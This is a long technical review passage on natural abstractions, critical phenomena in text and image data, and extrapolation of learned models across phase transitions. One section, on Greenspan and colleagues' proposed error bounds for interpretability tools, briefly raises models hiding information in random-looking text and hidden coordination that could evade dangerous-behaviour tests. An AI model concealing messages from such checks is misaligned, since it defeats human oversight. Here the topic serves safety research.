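Wentworth and Lorell also remark that a phase change alters both which functions of a patch are natural latents and the values of those functions. In a cold magnet, the natural latent between distant patches is their shared direction, which one can estimate by majority vote in either patch. In a hot magnet, the patches are independent, so there is nothing to estimate. When a gas freezes into a rigid solid, the position and orientation of the whole block become natural latents, because one can infer them from any piece of the solid.

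They treat this change of functions as the defining feature of a phase change. This definition fits freezing and the magnet's transition at T_c, but physicists also call it a phase change when only the values jump. When water boils, for example, temperature and density still describe both phases, and only the density jumps. The definition therefore covers only transitions that require new variables.

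The theory also describes the two sides of a transition better than the transition itself. At T_c, the direction is too unreliable to serve as a natural latent, but the patches are so strongly correlated that they can't be treated as independent without one.

### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems use the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A system that sees through a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and one with unlimited memory can list the right action for every situation without forming any abstractions.

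The clearest example is a game on a board of 6 × 6 black and white pixels, where a player moves a cursor and flips pixels. Player A scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Player B scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. Even with identical senses and the same limited memory, A will learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B will learn "rim" and "middle". The essay argues that if the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

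In reply, Wentworth accepts that the systems must share an environment but rejects most of the other restrictions. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people could detect them. Wentworth also accepts that disagreement between capable, general-purpose systems with different goals would count against the hypothesis. A system can avoid natural abstractions by simulating every detail, which is correct but takes an enormous amount of computation, or by using a summary that takes little computation but is wrong. Reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient has to use natural abstractions. Less capable systems may use different subsets of them, but these should all come from the same discrete set.

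The pixel game is a weak test of this claim. Its board starts in a random configuration, so its parts share no information for a natural latent to summarize, and the categories come from the scoring rules. In a gas, by contrast, even someone who only wants to predict where one particular molecule will be in an hour can do no better than use the gas's volume, temperature and density, unless they can make impossibly precise measurements. The gas therefore limits which summaries are useful, even though the observer's goals determine what they want to predict.

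This reply works best where scales are well separated. Near the critical point of a magnet, averages over blocks of 10, 20 or 40 spins all carry some information that larger averages lack, and no gap between scales gives an observer a sensible place to stop averaging. The best summary then depends on how large a region the observer wants to predict and how far away it is. This situation is much closer to the continuum of abstractions that the hypothesis rules out, so the objection is strongest where the argument about the magnet fails.

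### Bounding what a summary leaves out

Greenspan and colleagues want to make scale separation a property that researchers can establish for tools that interpret neural networks. Current tools aim to reconstruct a network's activations accurately or to produce features that people can understand. Neither aim limits the harm that could come from what the tools leave out. The group's concerns include models that hide information in apparently random text, and descriptions of a network's internal mechanisms that stop working when the inputs change slightly.

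The proposed guarantee is that, given a coarse description of the network, no change confined to the discarded details can alter a chosen observable by more than ε. The observable might be performance on a task or the result of a test for dangerous behavior. To state the guarantee, a researcher has to specify the features, the scale that separates fine from coarse, the observable and the acceptable error. The method should then return a smaller set of features, ranked by their importance for that observable, and a bound on the influence of everything else.

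Whether a detail can be safely discarded depends on the observable. For example, enlarging a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may split a single "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Ignoring these distinctions should do little harm if the observable is whether a text concerns science, but it would matter if the observable is whom the text credits with a discovery.

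Greenspan and colleagues distinguish a probabilistic bound, which they think is reasonably achievable, from a strict bound that covers every possible change. The two bounds can differ greatly. Suppose an observable includes the sum of 990 discarded quantities, each typically about 0.01 in size. If they vary independently, their sum is typically about 0.3, but if something pushes them all in the same direction, it is about 9.9. A safety guarantee would most need to exclude this kind of hidden coordination, which an average over ordinary inputs would probably miss.

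Both kinds of bound assume scale separation. Imagine a network whose activations vary along 1,000 independent directions. If ten directions have a variance of 1 and the others 0.0001, keeping those ten leaves out only 1% of the total variance, and the exact cutoff hardly matters. If the variance of the kth direction is instead 1/k, keeping the first ten leaves out 61%, and keeping the first 100 still leaves out 31%. The second network has no clear cutoff, and any bound based on total variance would be loose.

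Even a clear gap in variance would not be enough, because a small quantity can have a large effect. Greenspan and colleagues warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still influence large-scale behavior. A standard example is the coefficient b of the m⁴ term in Landau's theory, which is irrelevant in the renormalization sense in more than four dimensions. But below T_c the theory gives m² = a(T_c − T)/(2b), so setting b to zero would make the magnetization infinite. A researcher who ranked terms only by how quickly they shrink would wrongly discard b.

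Greenspan and colleagues expect that critical phenomena in a network, if they occur, might appear as sharp crossovers where different features become dominant as the scale changes. Near such a crossover, behavior could be especially fragile, and microscopic changes could have amplified effects on the observables that matter for safety. They therefore want to know how far a given description is from a critical point. They add that smooth crossovers may matter just as much and are harder to detect.

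This is still a research program, and the tool it calls for does not exist yet. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous scale separation first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They acknowledge that guarantees may weaken in realistic networks and that criticality may not carry over to networks at all. If discarding fine details changes the observable, the researcher may have chosen the wrong scale, cutoff or measure of relevance, or may have found a regime where no worst-case guarantee is possible. The magnet at T_c suggests one way to distinguish a bad cutoff from such a regime. Moving a badly chosen cutoff should help, but if structure exists at every scale, the discarded details will still matter wherever the cutoff is placed.

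## Whether language and images have critical structure

A network learns its features from data, so the physics of critical points is most directly relevant to those features if the data have phases or long-range correlations. Text and images have structure at many scales, but long-range correlations can also arise in systems far from a critical point.

### Correlations between distant symbols

At T_c, correlations in a magnet fall as a power of distance instead of exponentially. In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2017) looked for the same pattern in text by measuring how the mutual information between two characters changes with the distance between them in Wikipedia, a French corpus and Slate articles. It fell roughly as a power law, much as it does between spins along a line through a critical Ising grid. But much of the long-range information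 seemed to come from poems in the French corpus and from HTML-like markup in Wikipedia.

This result counts against Markov processes, which choose each symbol using only the previous one. Lin and Tegmark proved that no such process can produce a power law. Suppose each symbol is +1 or −1 and has a 90% chance of matching the previous one. The correlation is multiplied by 0.8 at every step, so at a distance of 100 symbols it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A longer memory helps in principle, but with a four-letter alphabet and a memory of 1,000 symbols, the process would need about 10⁶⁰² parameters.

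Grammars can produce correlations that fall much more slowly with distance. A context-free grammar repeatedly replaces single symbols with strings of new ones, much as a sentence divides into phrases and phrases into words. Suppose every symbol splits into two, and each new symbol copies its parent with the same 10% chance of an error. Two symbols 100 places apart typically have a common ancestor about seven generations back, because 2⁷ is 128. The path between them through the tree has only 14 steps, so their correlation is 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.04. Doubling the distance adds two steps and multiplies the correlation by 0.64, so the correlation falls as a power law of distance.

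### Power laws without a critical point

That grammar produces a power law without any tuning of the error rate, since a different rate only changes the exponent. This is the main objection to treating power laws in text as evidence of criticality. Kühn and Rosenow tested it in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026), using random grammars with 16 symbols to generate texts of up to 1,024 symbols. They raised each next-symbol probability to the power 1/T, rescaled the results, and varied the sampling temperature T. Low temperatures favor the most likely symbols, and high temperatures make the choices more even.

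In their main set of grammars, Kühn and Rosenow found that a power law fitted the correlations better than an exponential at every temperature they tried. The exponent changed smoothly with temperature, with no sign of a transition. The evidence is weakest at high temperatures, where as few as three levels of the tree gave correlations above the noise. Kühn and Rosenow explain the result by comparing the grammar to an Ising model on a tree, where correlations follow a power law at any temperature above zero for the same reason as in the copying grammar.

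A power law is therefore poor evidence of a critical point, but averages can still fail without one. In the copying grammar, we can sum the correlations over all pairs of symbols in a text of about a million symbols to find how many independent symbols would give an equally noisy average. The result is about 459,000 with a 20% error rate, 3,300 with 10%, and only 2 with 1%, which makes the average about as unreliable as a magnet's at T_c. If correlations fall as r^(−a), the usual rule that an average's error shrinks as 1/√n fails whenever a is below 1, whatever causes the power law. In this grammar, that happens at any error rate below about 15%.

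Hidden variables can also make a system look critical when it isn't. Zipf's law states that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank r by frequency. Mora and Bialek (2010) argued in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* that such a law is a signature of criticality. If the energy of a state is defined as E = −ln P, where P is its probability, and P is proportional to 1/r, then E equals ln r plus a constant. But r is also the number of states with energy up to E, so ln r is an entropy, and it increases linearly with energy. In an ordinary system, the graph of entropy against energy is curved, and the heat capacity is inversely related to the curvature. A straight line therefore corresponds to an infinite heat capacity, as at a critical point.

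In *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2013), Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta showed that the same pattern arises when many parts respond to the same unobserved variable. For example, someone could toss a million coins that don't affect one another, picking a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.7 for all of them before each round. If heads count as +1 and tails as −1, the average of a round typically differs from zero by 0.23, over 200 times as much as for fair coins. In text, topic, author and genre could play the role of that probability.

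Zipf's law also concerns how often words occur, not where. Lin and Tegmark note that one can easily construct sequences that obey it but have no power-law correlations.

### Information between blocks of text

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, say it is misleading to infer criticality from pairs of symbols. In a text that repeats its first symbol forever, the mutual information between two symbols never decays with distance, yet the first symbol is enough to predict all the rest. Chen and colleagues instead measured the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of text, using a language model to estimate how much the first block helps predict the second. In books and Wikipedia articles, this information grew as a power of block length over thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). In one-dimensional critical systems it grows only logarithmically, so text differs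 from them even if its pairwise correlations look similar.

In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) used four language models to extend the measurements to much longer documents. The exponents were 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific papers, so doubling the length of both blocks increases the shared information by about half. They also varied the two lengths separately. If text has the same structure at every scale, then whatever the ratio of the lengths, multiplying both by λ should multiply the shared information by λ^β, where β is the exponent. The data followed this closely for preceding blocks of 8 to 64 kilobytes.

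These numbers are estimates, since a model's improvement in prediction may not equal or bound the true mutual information. But the four models agreed well, and the method does not automatically produce a single power law, since computer code and formal proofs did not follow one. The benefit of doubling the context stayed flat up to about a kilobyte in code, and in proofs it peaked at a few hundred bytes.

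Chen and colleagues proved that a model's stored record of the past must grow at least as fast as the information the past carries about the future, or the model will lose some of that information. Since this information grows as a text gets longer, a summary with a fixed number of bits must leave out more and more of it. Over the lengths measured, prose also has no gap between scales where a summary could safely stop keeping details.

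However, Lufkin and colleagues attribute the pattern to a hierarchical process that works similarly at every level, which does not require a critical point. The information shared between blocks can also grow as a power law away from critical points. If we cut an Ising grid of N spins in half, the halves interact only along the cut, and the information they share grows as √N at any temperature above zero.

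### Random grammars and their transitions

To say that language is near a transition, we need a range of possible languages and a control parameter that moves between them. Eric De Giuli's Random Language Model supplies both. It is a collection of context-free grammars with N hidden symbols, which stand for categories such as "noun phrase". Each rule that replaces one hidden symbol with two others has a random weight e^X, where X is Gaussian with variance 1/(2ε). The parameter ε acts like a temperature: when it is large, all rules are about equally likely and the output is gibberish, but as it becomes small, a few rules dominate and the output has structure.

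Researchers disagreed about whether a true transition separates the two. Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021), in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, analyzed the proposed order parameter and concluded that there is no such transition. Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, found several transitions by taking a different limit, in which N grows and ε shrinks while x = ε ln N stays fixed.

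As x falls below 1, symbols with the same parent become correlated, although each symbol on its own is still equally likely to be any of the N. Below 1/2, some symbols become more common than others. At 1/8 there is a condensation transition, where the randomness per symbol drops from an amount that grows with ln N to a finite amount. Below this point, averaging over each symbol's N² possible rules fails because the few largest weights dominate the sum.

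The two results are compatible because a model with a fixed number of symbols has only smooth crossovers. Convergence to the limit is also very slow. Increasing N from 40 to a million moves the condensation point only from ε = 0.034 to ε = 0.009.

Giorlandino and colleagues place natural language near the condensation transition because the number of different words in a text grows roughly as the square root of its length, a pattern known as Heaps' law. In the model, the number of different rules used grows with an exponent of about 0.54 at x = 1/8 and only about 0.15 at x = 0.004. The comparison is suggestive, but it treats rules as if they were words. The model also predicts an exponent of about 1/2 over a range of x above 1/8, so Heaps' law is not specific to the transition.

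Their other evidence comes from *Large language models and the entropy of English*, where Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the next character keeps getting easier to predict as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters. Giorlandino and colleagues fitted a formula with two adjustable constants to one curve showing this improvement. De Giuli (2026) explains in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* that the fit assumes the slow improvement comes mainly from remaining uncertainty about the grammar.

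The measurements by Lufkin and colleagues could test this. According to the formula, if the context grows a thousandfold, the benefit of each further doubling should shrink by a factor of 3 or 4. Their exponents imply a factor of 6 to 14.

Other grammars have different transitions. Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2024), in *First numerical observation of the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition in language models*, simulated a grammar in which a symbol's replacement depends on other symbols, including distant ones. The grammar had power-law correlations throughout a low-temperature phase, not just at one temperature. Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, found the same behavior when replacement depended only on adjacent symbols. They suggest that symbols far apart in the finished text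 may have interacted while the text was still short.

If real languages belong to such a phase, they could be critical without any tuning. This depends on which family of grammars describes them, and nobody has established that.

### Transitions in generated text

The strongest case that natural language is critical comes from varying the sampling temperature of language models. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, converted generated text into part-of-speech tags and measured correlations between proper nouns. Below a temperature of about 1, the text was repetitive and the correlations leveled off at a positive value. Above it, the text was incomprehensible and the correlations decayed quickly. Near 1, they fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.2. The sum of the correlations grew with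 text length below the transition but leveled off above it, a size dependence that a true transition requires. The effect appeared only after about 100 training steps.

At a temperature of exactly 1, a model samples from the probabilities it has learned, so its text should resemble natural text most closely there. Surprisingly, the transition occurs at nearly the same temperature. That temperature is not universal, though. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, used a different measure on other models and found a transition near 1.2. These results all concern text that a model produces while reading its own output, so they do not establish that its features change abruptly when it reads text written by people.

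### The noise level at which an image changes class

Images provide a more direct test, because experimenters can control how much noise an image contains. A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to photographs for up to 1,000 steps, then used a diffusion model to remove it.

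With little noise, only details of the image changed. At around 500 steps, its class changed abruptly, for example from a dog to a jaguar. Smaller features changed gradually and could remain after the class changed, so the jaguar had the dog's paws and ears. A separate image classifier confirmed the pattern. The similarity between its outputs for the old and new images dropped sharply, while the similarity between its early-layer activations declined smoothly.

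They explained this with a grammar for images, in which a class produces parts, parts produce smaller features, and so on down a tree. Removing noise requires inferring each symbol from its noisy descendants, one level at a time. Information about the class survives all the way up the tree if the noise is below a critical level, but otherwise fades at each step until none is left. In an infinitely deep tree, the chance of recovering the class therefore drops abruptly at the critical noise level, while recovery of the lowest features changes smoothly.

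In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) then asked which symbols change together. Changing a symbol high in the tree rewrites everything below it, so changes near the transition come in large blocks. In the model, the correlation length of these changes diverges at the critical noise level. The typical size of a block, measured by a dynamical susceptibility (distinct from the physical and network susceptibilities), peaks at the same noise level.

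Researchers have found similar peaks in diffusion models trained on real text and images. For images, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that the correlations followed a power law across the whole picture when the noising process had run for 60% to 70% of its full duration.

This is better evidence for a transition than a power law in clean data, because both the class and the size of the blocks change with a control parameter. It also gives a reason to expect a feature that detects an image's class to fail suddenly as noise increases, while features for edges and textures degrade gradually. But the transition concerns how much can be recovered from a noisy image, so it does not imply that ordinary photographs are critical. A peak at one image size does not establish a divergence either. The argument also does not automatically extend to other distribution shifts, such as a change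 in background when huskies are photographed in snow.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If a hidden variable causes the correlations, they should disappear once we hold it fixed. Researchers could group texts by topic, author and genre and measure the correlations within each group. Lufkin and colleagues ran a partial test. They cut the earlier text into chunks and shuffled all but the nearest one, which leaves the overall topic and author unchanged. The information it gave about the following text then grew more slowly with length. A constant hidden variable therefore cannot explain all of that information, although the models may also perform worse on shuffled text.

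When we cannot observe a hidden variable, we can check how the variance of an average shrinks as the number of parts, N, grows. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) uses this check to distinguish the effects of hidden variables from those of critical interactions.

| Source of the fluctuations | Variance proportional to | Reduction when N grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|
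| Independent parts | 1/N | 100 times |
| Curie–Weiss magnet at its critical point | N^(−1/2) | 10 times |
| Two-dimensional Ising grid at T_c | N^(−1/8) | 1.8 times |
| Hidden variable shared by all parts | constant | none |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart without a very wide range of sizes.

Telling a hierarchy apart from a conventional critical point requires varying a control parameter and comparing several system sizes. A true transition sharpens as the system grows, whereas the fixed-tree grammars of Kühn and Rosenow changed smoothly with temperature. The equivalent test for images would be whether the peak in the dynamical susceptibility gets higher and narrower as the images get larger.

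Exponents also help distinguish the two explanations, because they vary continuously with the error rate in a hierarchy but don't depend on microscopic details within a conventional universality class. Books and scientific papers have similar exponents, which is compatible with either explanation, and two kinds of prose are too few to decide between them. Code is harder for the hierarchical explanation to account for, because its syntax is explicitly hierarchical but it has no single power law. A hierarchy probably produces a power law only if it works in much the same way at every level.

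## Training in one phase and predicting another

Whether ordinary text and photographs have phases is unsettled, but magnets, fluids and many other systems certainly do. Researchers can train a model on one phase of such a system and test it on another. These experiments bear on an argument for expecting learned features to break in the way that macro-variables do:

1. Training keeps the features that predict the target on the training data.
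2. Which summaries predict the target depends on the phase.
3. A change in the data that crosses a transition, or enters a critical regime, should therefore break features that an equally large change within one phase leaves intact.

The Ising grid is one case where the conclusion holds. Suppose a model must predict one spin using the spins in a large, distant corner of the grid, with no external field. At T = 1.5, the majority direction in the corner matches that spin 99% of the time, so a model trained at this temperature would learn to use the majority direction. Raising T by 0.5 lowers the match rate to 96%. Raising it by another 0.5 crosses the critical temperature and lowers the rate to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

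In the hot grid, however, the distant spin is independent of the corner, so no other feature of the corner would predict it better. A fall in accuracy therefore does not prove that a model learned the wrong features, because the input may no longer contain any information about the target.

The argument also assumes that the model learns nothing that holds in both phases. The Ising energy function is the same above and below T_c, so a model that had learned it could in principle predict how the hot grid behaves.

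### Five transitions seen from one side

Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, trained models on one side of five continuous transitions and tested them mainly on the other. Each model receives two numbers, a control parameter and a second coordinate, and predicts a physical quantity. For a Heisenberg magnet, whose spins can point in any direction, the quantity is the mean-field free energy at temperature T and magnetization m:

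f(T, m) = (1 − T_c/T)m²/2 + (T_c/T)³m⁴/12 + constant

Here T_c is 1.5. The models were trained on temperatures from 2 to 3 and had to predict the surface from 1 to 2. As in Landau's theory, the surface's lowest point at m = 0 splits in two below T_c. The temperature at which this split appears on a model's predicted surface is that model's estimate of T_c.

The second target is the Flory–Huggins free energy of a liquid mixture that separates when cooled. The third is the energy of a polaron, an electron that moves together with a distortion of the surrounding crystal. The polaron's lowest-energy state has nonzero momentum once the coupling between the two is strong enough. The last two targets are the temperature profile of a fluid heated from below and the measured electron spectrum of a copper-based superconductor.

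Wei and colleagues compared a multilayer perceptron, a neural network made of a plain stack of fully connected layers, with three simpler methods. Polynomial regression fits a sum of powers of the inputs. A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs, and also estimates its own uncertainty. Random Fourier features approximate this similarity-based approach with a fixed set of random waves. Each method received 2,000 samples, with a fifth held out for validation.

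The table gives the average error in the predicted quantity as a percentage of that quantity's standard deviation over the test region.

| Target | Predicted quantity: simpler methods | Predicted quantity: neural network | Transition point: simpler methods | Transition point: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg magnet | 5.5–7.8% | 28.8% | 1.3–4.7% | 15.7% |
| Liquid mixture | 0.0–2.4% | 36.5% | 0.4–3.7% | 34.2% |
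| Polaron | 2.3–3.5% | 39.5% | 0.4–0.9% | 14.9% |
| Heated fluid | 11.2–16.1% | 9.8% | 2.1–5.0% | 10.8% |
| Superconductor | 5.4–12.0% | 23.1% | not applicable | not applicable |

The simpler methods succeed because they fit the magnet's free energy, which at any fixed m varies smoothly with temperature, even through T_c. Only the position of its lowest point changes abruptly. The coefficient of m² is 0.25 at T = 3 and 0.125 at T = 2, and it passes through zero at T = 1.5. A polynomial that continues this trend produces the two new lowest points below T_c.

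Outside its training range, a neural network of this kind tends toward a straight line or a constant, depending on its activation function. Wei and colleagues also tried a network with the form of the free energy built in, so it only had to learn how the coefficients depend on temperature. The m² coefficient it learned never reached zero. A straight line with the true value and slope at T = 2 would have reached zero at T = 1.33, about 11% too low, so the network did worse than this crude extrapolation. Three other designs, two based on waves and one trained to respect known physical constraints, also failed to recover the new phase.

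The heated fluid was the only target for which the models trained on the more complicated phase. When the heating is weak, the fluid stays still and its temperature falls linearly with height. Stronger heating makes the fluid circulate (Rayleigh–Bénard convection) and flattens the temperature profile in the middle. The models trained on the circulating fluid and had to predict its behavior under weaker heating. The neural network had the lowest error in the temperature profile because its output hardly changed outside the training range, and the true profile of a still fluid does not depend on the heating.

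But the same network was the worst at locating the start of convection. Its error was 10.8% on a logarithmic scale, or about a factor of two in the Rayleigh number, the usual measure of heating strength. The Gaussian process was off by about 15% on the same scale. A model can therefore have a low average error across a transition and still be seriously wrong about where the transition is.

These results depend heavily on a method's inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to choose among functions that fit the training data equally well. Some of that bias came from already knowing that a transition occurs. For the polaron, Wei and colleagues fixed the polynomial's degree at four because that is the lowest degree that lets the minimum move smoothly away from zero momentum. Someone who did not expect a transition would have had less reason to choose that degree.

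Both free-energy targets are also mean-field models, so they test whether a method can predict across a transition but not whether it can handle critical fluctuations. Polynomial regression fits a smooth surface, as Landau's theory does, so for the two-dimensional Ising grid it would normally predict the mean-field exponent of 1/2 instead of the true 1/8.

### Bounding the error without labels

Wei and colleagues also derived a limit on the error in the new phase that requires no measurements there. It applies to methods whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as powers of the temperature. Suppose that the error r is also a weighted sum of those features, with weights w. Its mean square over the training region P and the test region Q is then

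E_P[r²] = wᵀBw and E_Q[r²] = wᵀAw

The matrix B contains the average of each product φᵢφⱼ over the training region, and A contains the same averages over the test region. The ratio of the two errors is largest when w satisfies

Aw = λBw

for the largest possible λ, which is called the largest generalized eigenvalue of A and B. The mean squared error in the test region is therefore at most λ times the mean squared error in the training region. Calculating λ requires only the inputs, because neither matrix contains the quantity being predicted.

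For example, suppose we fit a straight line to data with t between −1 and 1, and use it for t between 2 and 4. The features are 1 and t. The average of t is 0 in the first range and 3 in the second, and the average of t² is 1/3 in the first and 28/3 in the second. The condition on λ becomes

(1 − λ)(28/3 − λ/3) − 9 = 0, or λ² − 29λ + 1 = 0

The larger solution is about 29, so the typical error can grow by a factor of at most √29, or about 5.4. The worst case is almost entirely an error in slope. Moving the test range to between 5 and 7 doubles the distance between the centers of the two ranges and raises λ to 110, which nearly quadruples the bound on the squared error.

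Higher powers of t grow faster, but for polynomials of any fixed degree the bound grows as a power of the distance. For a fixed set of waves, the bound grows no faster than a power of the distance and eventually stops growing, because each wave has a maximum height. As Wei and colleagues moved the training region away from each transition, the measured errors followed this pattern fairly well, and the errors stayed below the bound for all five targets. An older bound, based only on the volumes of the two regions, is too loose to be useful in practice because it allows the mean squared error of the magnet's polynomial to grow by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁴.

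The bound fails if the error is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the true curve in the example is t², the best-fitting line over the training range is a constant, and the mean squared error grows about 1,050 times instead of 29 times. Wei and colleagues say only the magnet meets the condition exactly, but even its free energy contains 1/T and 1/T³, which are not polynomials in T. The bound held anyway, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that it will hold for the next problem.

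The bound also contains no critical temperature, so it depends on where the two regions are but not on whether a transition lies between them. With a smooth target and suitable features, it therefore gives the same guarantee for a shift across a transition as for an equally large shift within one phase, which contradicts the third step of the argument.

In the training region, nearly every true value lay within two standard deviations of the Gaussian process's prediction. Across the transition, the model's own estimate of its squared error rose and fell in the same places as the true error, but was about ten times too small for the magnet and five times too small for the superconductor. Measuring a few points in the new phase did not reliably show the size of the error either. For the magnet, error estimates from 20 measurements were less than half the true error more often than not.

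### Shifts within a phase and across a boundary

Wei and colleagues did not test their networks on an equally large shift within the training phase. Neural networks of this kind often extrapolate badly anyway, so the errors in the new phase may have little to do with the transition.

A better comparison is *Unsupervised machine learning of topological phase transitions from experimental data* (2021), in which Käming, Dawid and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on images of ultracold potassium atoms held in a lattice of laser light. The experimenters shook the lattice, and the shaking frequency determined the phase. The phases are topological, which means they differ in an integer that describes the quantum states as a whole, not in a local order parameter.

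The autoencoder was trained only on images taken at frequencies up to 5.5 kilohertz. Above that frequency, its reconstruction error formed plateaus, with steps near the phase boundaries. Changing the frequency therefore affected the error much less within a phase than across a boundary, as the argument predicts.

A larger reconstruction error could simply mean that the images had become harder to compress. Ng and Yang (2023), in *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions via modified anomaly detection with autoencoders*, found that even when an autoencoder trains on every phase, its error measures how disordered the input is. The same problem affects *Uncovering Magnetic Phases with Synthetic Data and Physics-Informed Training* (2025), in which an autoencoder trained on ordered magnetic patterns reconstructed disordered ones less accurately. Käming and colleagues have a good answer to this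 problem, because when they trained at high frequencies, the pattern reversed and the low-frequency images became harder to reconstruct.

Two of their other results fit the argument less well. When the autoencoder was trained at low frequencies, its error was largest at high frequencies, although the integer that defines the phase is the same in both ranges. It also generalized poorly when the experimenters changed the relative timing of the shaking in two directions. Its features could therefore fail for reasons other than a phase boundary.

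Some theory supports expecting success within a phase. Huang, Kueng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* that a learning algorithm can efficiently predict properties of a quantum system's lowest-energy state after training on other systems in the same phase. The proof requires an energy gap above that state, and it does not imply that every method fails in a different phase.

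In *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models* (Zhu, Qiao and Ran, 2026), networks had to work out which pairs of 12 spins were linked from how the average value of each spin changed over time. Only 25 of the 66 possible links were present, so a program that always answered "no link" would be right 62.1% of the time. All the networks trained at a temperature of 1.

The equation that Zhu and colleagues simulated implies a critical temperature, though they do not identify one. If the coupling is 1, magnetization can persist only at temperatures below the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. That eigenvalue is at least 4.2, the average number of links per spin. The system therefore stays in the ordered phase when cooled from the training temperature, but leaves it when heated enough.

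Cooling by a factor of 20 reduced a transformer's accuracy from about 90% to about 75%, while heating by the same factor reduced it to below 62.1%. The argument predicts this difference, but the effect of the links on the spins also shrinks roughly as 1/T in the hot phase, so the transformer may have failed there because the signal became weak rather than because it needed different features.

A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, had a much steadier score, staying near 63% as the temperature fell. It predicted only about three links at every temperature, so most of its score came from correctly reporting missing links. A feature can therefore look stable under a shift because it contributed little even before the shift.

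### Individual events at a critical point

These experiments all test what happens on the far side of a transition. In work that dates from 2019, Pun, Matin and colleagues studied prediction at the critical point itself (*Prediction in a driven-dissipative system displaying a continuous phase transition*, 2021). They used a simple earthquake model in which each site on a grid holds some stress. A site that reaches a threshold fails and passes most of its stress to its four neighbors, which may then fail too. The size of an event is the number of sites that fail.

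The control parameter is the noise, a random variation in the stress that remains on a site after it fails. Event sizes follow a power law up to a cutoff, and the cutoff diverges as the noise falls toward a critical value of about 0.07. Halving the distance to that value makes the cutoff about five times larger.

Below the critical noise, the average stress on the grid correlated strongly with the size of the next event, but at or above it the correlation was weak. This is direct evidence for the second premise, because the same macro-variable is informative in one phase and nearly useless in the other.

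Pun and colleagues then removed the average and variance of the stress from the data and trained a convolutional network to predict event sizes from the remaining pattern. The network's error peaked at the critical noise, where it failed for events of every size. Away from that point, it could predict events larger than the cutoff but not the smaller ones that followed the power law. Large events tend to start in patches of high stress, which the network had learned to recognize. Near the critical noise, these patches stood out less from their surroundings.

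The training appears to have included grids at the critical noise, so a shift in the data does not seem to explain this failure. The failure looks more like the unpredictable magnetization of a critical magnet, which is caused by large fluctuations and not by a badly chosen variable. But the network was small, with four convolutional layers, and no later study seems to have repeated the test with a modern network. Some of the randomness also enters during the event, so no model could have predicted it from the stress beforehand. The result therefore does not show how much of the error a better model could remove.

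### Learning equations that hold on both sides

The argument might not apply to a model that learns the rules generating the behavior, not just a summary of it. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* for systems with only a few variables. Such systems can undergo a bifurcation, a change in the kind of long-term behavior that occurs when a control parameter passes a certain value. For example, the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, settle to a steady state at moderate heating and become chaotic once their control parameter exceeds about 24.74.

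Trede and colleagues trained networks on the steady regime alone. This could work because a system passes through many other states before it settles, and the same equations govern all of them. Standard models of this type learn one set of shared weights and, for each example, a small feature that adjusts them. The feature often tracks the true control parameter, so one can extrapolate it to values outside the training data. These models still failed at the transition to chaos, and Trede and colleagues identified three reasons.

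First, the feature can alter every interaction between the variables, while the true parameter in the Lorenz equations alters only one. Training leaves small errors in the other interactions, and these errors grow in proportion to how far the network extrapolates, until they cause false bifurcations. Penalizing unnecessary dependence on the feature let the network reproduce chaotic behavior well outside its training range.

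Second, a single feature controls both where the steady states are and how quickly the system approaches or leaves them. In the Lorenz equations, the positions change roughly as a square root of the control parameter, while the rates change linearly, so no single feature can extrapolate both correctly. Trede and colleagues split the feature into two, one for the positions and one for the rates. They tested this on the Selkov model, a chemical system that goes from steady to oscillating and back to steady as its parameter changes. Networks trained only on the first steady regime predicted both transitions. Giving a standard model two features without separate roles did not have the same effect.

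The third problem affects models that advance in discrete time steps, and the researchers could only estimate its size. If a quantity grows at a rate p, it is multiplied by e^(pΔt) in each step of length Δt. A model that is linear in p can match 1 + pΔt but misses the next term, (pΔt)²/2. That error is 0.005 when pΔt is 0.1 and 0.125 when it is 0.5. For a tolerance of 0.01, the model is reliable only when pΔt is below about 0.14. Trede and colleagues derived a matrix version of this limit that anyone can calculate from the trained model, but it covers only this source of error.

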